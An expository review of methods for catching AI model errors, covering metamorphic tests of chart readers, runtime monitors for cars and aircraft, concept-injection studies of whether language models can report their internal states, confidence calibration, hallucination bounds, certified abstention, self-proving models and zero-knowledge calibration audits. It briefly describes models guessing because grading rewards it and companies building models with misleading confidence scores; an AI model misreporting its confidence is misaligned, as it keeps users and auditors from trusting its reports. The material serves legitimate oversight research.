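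A better test changes the data in a way that should change the answer by a known amount. If the tester doubles every bar, the right answer doubles, so a consistent model should go from 45 to 90. This model reads 85, which exposes the error. But doubling doesn't expose the error in a model that always reads 10% too high, because its answer goes from 44 to 88, as expected. Adding 10 to every bar does expose this error, because the model reads 55 instead of 54.

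In general, let e be the model's error, as a function that turns the right answer a into the model's answer, and let φ be the effect of an edit on the right answer. The edit fails to detect the error exactly when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

In mathematical terms, e and φ commute. If an edit shouldn't change the answer, then φ(a) = a, and any error that stays the same across versions satisfies the equation. More edits of this kind therefore can't detect such errors. An edit that should multiply the answer and one that should add to it together detect every response of the form αa + β except the correct one, where α = 1 and β = 0.

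Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. Of its answers to 900 chart questions, 97 were wrong but stayed the same in at least three quarters of the restyled versions.

| Edit | Errors exposed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the largest item | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 |

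The combined test caught 53.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 14% of right answers. For 28.9% of the errors, no edit revealed anything.

On 150 charts with six labels, rotating all the labels in a cycle instead of swapping two raised detection from 5.3% to 44.0%. Khanbayov and Kurban say that this eightfold gain matches their theory, in which the number of undetectable label errors falls from 48 to 6. The match seems to be a coincidence, because the theory concerns errors that escape detection, and their share fell only from 94.7% to 56.0%.

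Real scenes are harder to edit than charts, but a car's movement changes its distance to an obstacle by an amount its wheel sensors can measure. If the car moves 5 metres towards a stationary obstacle, the estimated distance should fall by 5 metres. The check can detect a network that overestimates every distance by 10%, because it will report a fall of 5.5 metres. However, a network that always adds 2 metres will still report a fall of 5 metres and pass, even though its error could cause a crash.

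### What cars and aircraft use

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, reviews monitors that check a car's vision system for errors. Some use the network's confidence, some predict a drop in its accuracy, some compare sensors or algorithms with one another, and others use records of how the system performed in similar conditions. After a warning, the car can hand control to a human driver or, if it is more highly automated, perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that comparing algorithms works only if enough of them are right.

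A monitor can miss many of a network's errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues checked TaxiNet's heading estimates using rules about the activity of its internal units. The estimates were right for 76% of the images that passed the check, compared with 70% of all images. Their tables imply that the check let through about two thirds of the heading errors, rejecting 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading (34%), along with 11% of those with a right one.

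Monitors with a proven guarantee often limit false alarms instead of missed errors. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) uses several networks to predict where a pedestrian will walk, and raises an alarm when the networks disagree too much. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that ordinary behaviour triggers the alarm at a chosen rate. For a target of 4%, the actual rate was 4.4%. No theorem limits how often the monitor misses unusual behaviour, because the calibration data contain only ordinary behaviour.

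After an alarm, the car stops relying on the predictions and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at a stated maximum speed. In the simulations, it avoided every collision, even when the pedestrian ran straight at it. This fallback needs no prediction of what the pedestrian will do, but it still needs to know where the pedestrian is, so it would not help if the camera missed the pedestrian altogether.

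Safety standards have only partly adapted to such failures. Bensalem and colleagues explain that established standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, focus on malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A network that misreads a snowy sign falls under ISO 21448. They add that current standards and guidelines give only high-level principles and don't specify concrete methods.

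*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2020 plan to approve pilot-assistance systems by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. In its early guidance, the agency asked for an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the training process and data, explanations of the system's behaviour, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A 2022 report from the US Federal Aviation Administration studied landing with a single camera and empirically evaluated a network that estimates both the aircraft's position and its own uncertainty.

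## Whether language models can report their own internal states

A landing network can output its uncertainty only as a number, but a language model can answer in words when someone asks how sure it is. The answer is hard to interpret because the model learned from text in which people describe their own doubts and thoughts, and it can produce similar sentences whatever is happening inside it. The answer is useful as a warning only if it depends on the state it describes.

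A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, which make up the model's internal state. To count as introspection, a report on that state must meet Lindsey's four conditions: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. If a model says it is a neural network only because training taught it to, its report is accurate but not grounded, since the report would stay the same if the model's state changed. A model that infers from its own replies that it keeps mentioning the sea fails internality, because it has only read its output. Metacognitive representation rules out reports that merely express an impulse. For example, if something makes the word "love" more likely, the model may write "I am thinking about love" only because of that impulse.

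### Injecting a concept

Checking a model's report about its internal state requires knowing the true state, so Lindsey creates a known state in the model. For a word such as "bread", Lindsey records the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts, adds the vector to its activations at one layer, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

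A trial counts as a success if the reply is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models that Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3% for that prompt, by the Clopper-Pearson bound. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is "no", so a general bias towards answering "yes" doesn't explain its successes.

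The prompt helps a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth condition is indirect.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to write that, without asking it to look for injections. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to decide whether a word was its own.

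### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

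Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong identifications of the injected concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least resemble it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. They attribute the correct identifications to a side effect of the injection, which makes the injected word more likely to appear in any reply.

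Replacing Qwen's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the name of the concept raised its rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4 points. This suggests that detection and naming use different mechanisms.

Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But with an injection, Qwen also agreed with plainly false statements. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as readily as one into itself. At layers where this bias was weaker, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made any of the false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think it can detect some injections.

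Singh and colleagues argue that even this detection may be a reaction to anything unusual. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but its activations are left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injection in the gaslight trials too. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, Llama mostly chose altered activations and Qwen mostly chose no change. Neither model distinguished altered prompts from altered activations.

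Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that test whether a model can label sentences according to its own activations. A researcher computes a number from the activations for each sentence, labels the sentence "high" or "low", shows the model some labelled examples, and asks it to label new ones. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model or better, so success at this task does not require access to the activations. When the labels came from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

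Even a model that passed the gaslight test would face the objection that it might not represent its own state in any interesting sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size could be very reliable without doing so. I think this objection matters more for whether to use the word "introspection" than for safety, since a reliable alarm is useful however it works. The gaslight result is a bigger problem in practice, because unusual prompts are common and a user can do little with an alarm that can't distinguish them from tampering.

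### What a simple probe can read

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reports with what an outsider can read from its activations. The model, OLMo 3 32B, reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers add a vector to the activations of one of them. It then has to say which sentence's activations they changed, and random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The researchers also use a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe computes a weighted sum of these activations for each sentence, using weights fitted to 288 labelled trials, and picks the sentence with the largest sum.

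The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector. The probe read layer 24 of 64.

| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | – | 37.7% |

The early checkpoint contained the information but did not report it. Even a network with random weights carried some of it to the end of the prompt. In a separate test on random networks, a probe located a stronger disturbance 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens of text. Rubin and colleagues infer that locating an injection is easy because the disturbance leaves a trace that a weighted sum can detect. Success at this task therefore doesn't imply that a model could explain its reasoning or judge the reliability of its answers. The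 comparison is also uneven because only the probe had labelled examples. Nor does a probe's success show that the model uses the same trace.

The released model also fails the stricter test of privileged access that Song and colleagues proposed, at least if the third party can read activations. The probe was more accurate than the model and needed only the first 25 of the 64 layers to run. An operator with access to the weights would do better to train a probe than to ask the model, but a customer who sees only the text can't train one.

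A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, but other tools translate activations into ordinary text. These translations can be fluent but wrong, just as self-reports can, so researchers need to test them, too, against internal states they already know.

### How the report arises

Studies of the models' internal workings give the best evidence that the reports are more than an accident of the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B comes to report a disturbance injected into its activity. The study looked for features, which are patterns of activity picked out by a separately trained network. Late in the model, "gate" features push the answer towards "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features, called "evidence carriers", each respond to some kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates.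 Resetting the most important gates to their normal activity during injections reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

If a vector simply pushed the model towards "yes", subtracting it would push the model towards "no". Macar and colleagues tested pairs of easily detected concepts by adding the difference between their vectors in one test and subtracting it in another. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

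The ability came from later training. The base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, reported an injection about as often in trials with one as in trials without one (42.3%). OLMo first distinguished the two kinds of trial after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts, with no false alarms. The low success rates in other experiments may therefore partly reflect models' tendency to avoid claiming that they have thoughts.

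These experiments rely on another language model to grade free-form replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this weakness in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* by injecting a concept at one of ten tokens, or nowhere, and reading the answer from the first token of the reply. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights located the injection in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. False alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's experiment. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the three models reported an injection in 11%, 37% and 12% of trials without one. The success rates are for concepts that Zou and colleagues selected because the models had located them well in earlier trials.

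They traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In each model, 32 "gate" heads influence whether it reports any position, and one or two "router" heads influence which position it reports. In one experiment, they copied gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the injection position from the router run in 38% to 40% of trials and the one from the gate run in 3% to 5%.

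Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an internal change is introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's conditions. The two studies show a causal path from the disturbance to the report that doesn't pass through written text, which supports grounding and internality. But a circuit that collects evidence of many kinds of disturbance is also what one would expect of a general anomaly detector, and neither study tests whether the circuit reacts differently to a strange prompt.

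### What stated confidence tracks

Injected thoughts are artificial, whereas users often ask models how confident they are. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what this stated confidence measures. A model first answers a question and states its confidence. Later it is shown its answer again and either commits to it or replaces it with "I don't know". The model is not told about this choice until after it has stated its confidence.

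Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well a model's stated confidence predicts its later decision with how well it predicts whether the answer is right. Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by 16 percentage points on average. The output probability of the model's chosen answer showed no reliable gap between the two. In the four models that answer without reasoning first, this probability was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 62% to 80%, compared with 53% to 65% for confidence stated on a scale of ten labelled levels.

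The gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right. If the model commits whenever that estimate is above a threshold, the estimate will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the output probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 64%, but its median for correctness was 49%, no better than chance. This supports the view that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to stand by the answer. The argument depends on the output probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness, which is less plausible for models that reason before answering. For those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the output probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

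Activations in Gemma 4 31B are consistent with this. A linear probe on activations from just after the answer, before the prompt about committing, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 94%. A probe for correctness reached 66%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that the two kinds of confidence correlate only partly (0.3 to 0.4), and that each helps predict abstention when the other is known.

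A model's stated confidence may thus reflect its internal state fairly well but still be a poor warning of errors. The model can accurately report that it is ready to commit to an answer even when that answer is wrong.

### Games that avoid self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can act on it. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, to get the most right answers as a team. A model that can use its own confidence should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman identified in an earlier test.

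The correlation between being right in the earlier test and choosing to answer rather than delegate was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. The models often relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

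In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must give a different one without seeing the original. It can do this reliably only by working out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman found that choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic did not explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on either question set. Newer models tended to do better in both games, and the newest in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may well exceed these figures.

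### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can substantially improve confidence reports, but the result depends on what the training rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) reward faithfulness, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. If eight of ten samples give the same answer, a faithful confidence in that answer is about 80%.

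Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict what share of its confidence scores are faithful. From the predicted share F_pred and the true share F, it computes

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F)²

If a response is more faithful than the average of the model's other attempts, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its reward by 1 + Z. With a true share of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.3, Z is 0.75, so the multiplier is 1.75 instead of the maximum of 2. Training therefore favours faithful responses with accurate self-assessments.

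Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The Brier score compares the consistency of the model's answers with whether they were right, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.20 |
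| Llama 3.1 8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without self-assessment | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 0.19 |

For Llama, the self-assessment step improved faithfulness but made consistency less predictive of correctness. A model can be perfectly faithful and still wrong, for example if it gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples and states 100% confidence.

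Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, reward confidence that matches correctness. A response with stated confidence p earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q, so an honest probability earns the most. Training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model could achieve good calibration by always stating 36%, but that would give a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

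They also trained a model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" in the middle of its reasoning, while it can still look something up. The training penalized unmarked mistakes more than marked ones. A small probe on the activations around the marker then determines whether to search. After training, the marker and probe together triggered a search for 88.2% of wrong answers (576 of 653), compared with 15.1% (128 of 848) before.

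### What a proof would need

Every result here comes from an experiment on sampled concepts, prompts or questions, so none proves that a model will report a state whenever it has one, or that it will never report a state it lacks.

Some of the experiments could support a statistical guarantee. If a researcher fixed the prompt, layer and strength in advance and drew 821 concepts independently from a stated list, Hoeffding's inequality would put the detection rate for the whole list within 4.7 percentage points of the measured rate, with 95% confidence. Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results, as many of these studies do, would require a correction. The larger problem is that the guarantee would cover only injected concepts, which ordinary conversations don't contain, and a model that detects all of them might still fail to notice that it is guessing.

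Part of the grounding condition can serve as the specification for a worst-case guarantee. It requires that, for a given prompt, the model answers "yes" for every injected vector in a stated set and "no" without an injection. Proving this is a verification query, but one with 5,120 input values for each altered token in OLMo 3 32B. Verification programs already fail on many queries about small vision transformers, and OLMo has about 420,000 times as many weights as those models.

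Accuracy is harder to specify. After an injection, the researcher knows what the model should report. But nobody has a formula for which activations would make a report such as "I worked this out instead of remembering it" true.

Faithful confidence is an exception because it concerns something measurable. Barber's theorem limits what labelled data can show about a single input that never repeats, but anyone can run a language model on the same question many times. With 100 independent samples and a fixed rule for which answers count as the same, Hoeffding's inequality gives the model's consistency on that question to within 14 percentage points. This can certify that a report is faithful for a single input, but it also makes the report unnecessary, since the samples already measure consistency. The samples don't show whether the model is right. They may disagree because the question has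 several good answers rather than because the model is ignorant, as with the spread of forecasts for the coins. Bounding the rate of mistakes requires questions with checked answers.

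## Guarantees placed on a model's answers from outside

A language model can report its own state faithfully and still give no warning of a mistake. The alternative is to put the guarantee on its answers, using checks that don't depend on what the model reports. Such checks are useful because a model can state falsehoods when its training data is bad, and also when it has learned to imitate its training text well.

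### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) must produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, if it predicts well. This holds even if every training document is true. The theorem covers facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules.

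In this theorem, "calibrated" refers to how often the model produces a statement when it writes freely, not to the confidence it attaches to an answer, as it usually does. Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces statement y, and p(y) the probability that a new document from the training source contains y. The model is calibrated if, for every value z, the statements with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z.

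Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and each document states the correct birthday of one of them, chosen at random. After 1,000 documents, about 632 people have appeared at least once and 368 have not. A new document therefore has a 36.8% chance of being about one of the 368. One calibrated model gives each of the 632 known birthdays a probability of 1/1,000 and divides the remaining 36.8% evenly among all pairings of the other 368 people with the 365 dates. Each pairing gets a probability of 1/365,000, which matches the pairings' average frequency in new documents. But only one pairing in 365 is true, so about 36.7% of the model's statements are false.

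The training data show roughly how large this share will be. By a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next document contains a new fact is close to the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. In the town, about 368 people appear exactly once, so the estimate is again 36.8%. Kalai and Vempala's bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 3r/δ − √( 6 ln(6/δ) / n )

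Here M is the share of the n training documents whose fact appears only once, C is the model's calibration error, and r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. With a million documents, a million false statements for every true one and δ = 1%, the last two terms add up to less than 1%. But for birthdays, r is 1/364 and the third term alone is 82%, so the bound is useless.

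The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely, given the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without part of this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training data until the bound is vacuous. The bound also doesn't predict the exact rate of hallucination. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated it as an equality and found that the weights on M and C varied a lot between models and datasets.

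### Why "I don't know" escapes the theorem

A model that only repeats the town's 632 known birthdays never states a falsehood, but it isn't calibrated, because known birthdays make up all of its statements and only 63.2% of new documents. Its calibration error C is 36.8%, which reduces the bound to zero. Training to predict text discourages this behaviour, since the usual loss becomes infinite if the model gives a real document zero probability.

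Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − D

S is the share of the N training examples whose question gets an actual answer exactly once, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. D is a weaker measure of calibration error that compares the model with the training text at a single probability threshold. This version does work for birthdays, where the model must get at least 19% wrong if S is 20%, N is a billion and D is zero.

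A model can escape the bound by abstaining, which makes D large. People who write about someone's birthday usually know it, so the training text nearly always gives a date. A model that says "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't learned about no longer imitates that text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers some questions using a database and a calculator, declines all others, and never hallucinates. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, and the theorem doesn't rule out a model that attaches accurate confidence scores to its answers.

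Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade them rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point and "I don't know" has no chance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is q, answering then earns on average

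q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q > t. For t = 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). This is Chow's rule turned into a grading scheme. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper has no experiment showing that a change in grading reduces guessing.

A test can also measure guessing directly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calculates a "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test from the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

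wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one answers 240 of the remaining 400 incorrectly and abstains on 160, its rate is 60%. If the other answers 20 incorrectly and abstains on 380, its rate is 5%. The measure leaves out how many questions a model gets right, so a model that always abstains would score a perfect 0%.

### Two thresholds for two kinds of mistake

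Certifying a confidence threshold on a calibration set also works for language models, but a single threshold handles some questions badly. For example, "Why did Einstein win two Nobel Prizes?" has no right answer, because he won only one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separates the questions a model answers wrongly from those it should not answer at all.

Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion weights on up to 300 questions each, half of them unanswerable. Confidence, measured by the probability of the words in the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but hardly separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, confidence was on average 1.03 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but only 0.14 higher for wrong answers than for answers to unanswerable questions.

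A linear probe on the model's activations recognised unanswerable questions much better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 97% to 99% compared with 54% to 67%. Much of the probe's performance came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier given only the words reached 87%. However, the probe hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Wagner's policy therefore lets the model answer only if the probe's score and the confidence are both above their thresholds.

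The certificate limits two rates. The model may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and may give its answer to at most 50% of the answerable questions that it would get wrong. Wagner certifies the limits as follows:

1. Train the probe and choose both thresholds on one part of the data.
2. Freeze them, and count the two kinds of mistake on a separate calibration set.
3. Compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound for each rate. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

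On Llama 3.1 8B, the policy answered none of 41 unanswerable questions in the calibration set, so the first bound is 7%. It gave 3 of 18 wrong answers, so the second bound is 38%. Both bounds are within their limits.

The table shows the answer rate, in percent, on test questions that the model would get right. Wagner calls this rate "coverage", but it is not the coverage of a prediction set. A tick means that both limits were certified. The combined score merges the two signals into one number.

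| Policy | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 12 ✓ | 38 | 27 ✓ | 31 ✓ | 41 |
| Probe only | 50 | 12 | 55 ✓ | 44 ✓ | 35 ✓ |
| Combined score | 88 ✓ | 75 | 73 | 81 ✓ | 47 |
| Two thresholds | 62 | 75 | 100 | 75 ✓ | 47 ✓ |

A single confidence threshold can meet the limit on unanswerable questions only if it is so high that it also blocks most right answers. On Llama, two thresholds let through 75% of the right answers instead of 31%, but this comparison uses only 16 questions, so the difference is 12 right answers instead of 5. When Wagner split the same data at random 100 times, the two-threshold policy was certified in 68 of the splits, and its average answer rate was 59%.

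The combined score did slightly better than two thresholds on Llama. Wagner's results include bounds on both risks for the combined score, even though Wagner argues that only separate thresholds can certify the two risks separately. The advantage of two thresholds is that they show why the model declined.

A limit that lets a model give up to 50% of its wrong answers is also very lenient. Llama got 42% of answerable questions right. If it gave 75% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, nearly half of the answers it gave to those questions would be wrong. The two-threshold policy could not certify a limit of 30% or less for any model, partly because each calibration set had only 18 to 23 wrong answers.

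On real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption, the probe's AUROC fell to between 69% and 73%, and confidence was close to chance. Wagner could still certify, for four of the five models, that the model answers at most 15% of the questions with false assumptions, but the models then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

When told to look for false assumptions in every question, Llama objected to 74% of the false assumptions but also to 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave this instruction only for questions that the probe flagged, Llama objected to 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions.

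### Answers that carry a proof

For some tasks, a user can check each answer instead of relying on an error rate. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary program, written by people, that may ask the model several questions before it accepts or rejects. It must have two properties:

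- **Completeness:** for every input, some prover can always convince it of the right answer.
- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with a probability above s.

Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code. If one check accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s = 1/2, running it 20 times with fresh random choices reduces that probability to less than one in a million. The model's own guarantee is statistical. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β over inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

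Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and supplies the numbers 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model answered 51 instead, no proof could work, because 51 doesn't divide 212. The verifier uses no random choices, and its soundness error is exactly zero.

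Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

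The last model proved 960 of its 1,000 answers. The verifier rejected the other 40, of which 14 were wrong and 26 were right but lacked a valid proof. Rejections therefore serve as warnings that cover every wrong answer, with false alarms on only 2.6% of inputs. If the inputs change, the model may prove fewer answers, but the verifier will still reject every wrong one.

This kind of guarantee requires an exact definition of a right answer and a way to check one with less work than finding it. In theory, a suitable verifier exists for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power. Recognizing road signs doesn't qualify, because nobody can define the right answer for every image. Neither does stating someone's birthday, because no calculation can establish it,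 and the user would have to look it up in a register and trust the register.

External guarantees on a model's answers are used mainly in machine-checked mathematics. A model writes a proof in the language of a checker such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Amit and colleagues count such systems as self-proving models. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and a rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

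Replacing the program with a second language model removes the guarantee. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model acting as verifier may reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones on topics near the limit of its ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the answers such a verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. Human verifiers have a similar problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

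### Auditing confidence without seeing the model

Many decisions come with no proof that users can check, so users depend on the confidence that a company reports for its model. A company can misreport this confidence, either by inventing scores or by building a model that produces misleading ones. An auditor could test the calibration, but companies usually won't share their weights.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor supplies reference data, which are labelled examples that the company preferably hasn't seen. The audit then has four steps:

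1. The company commits to its weights. The commitment hides them but prevents the company from changing them later.
2. For each reference example, the company proves that the model's probabilities came from the committed weights.
3. It proves that it has sorted the examples into bands by confidence, and added up the confidence and the number of right answers in each band, without revealing the totals.
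4. It proves whether the calibration error in every band is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The second step rules out invented scores, and the fourth is meant to expose a misleading model. Checking each band matters because an average can hide a large error in one of them. In a test on loan data, Rabanser and colleagues suppressed the model's confidence for about 2% of applicants. The expected calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the error in the affected band was 0.114.

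Computing time depends heavily on the model. The table shows the time on a laptop for one reference example and for 1,000. The figures for faces are estimates.

| Data | Time per example | Data exchanged per example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.42 seconds | 2.79 MB | 7 minutes |
| Incomes | 0.73 seconds | 4.84 MB | 12 minutes |
| Faces (ResNet-50) | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB | 3.9 days |

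Auditing this way is practical for the small networks that process loan applications, but already burdensome for an image classifier such as ResNet-50. Large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights, so auditing one would probably be impractical at present.

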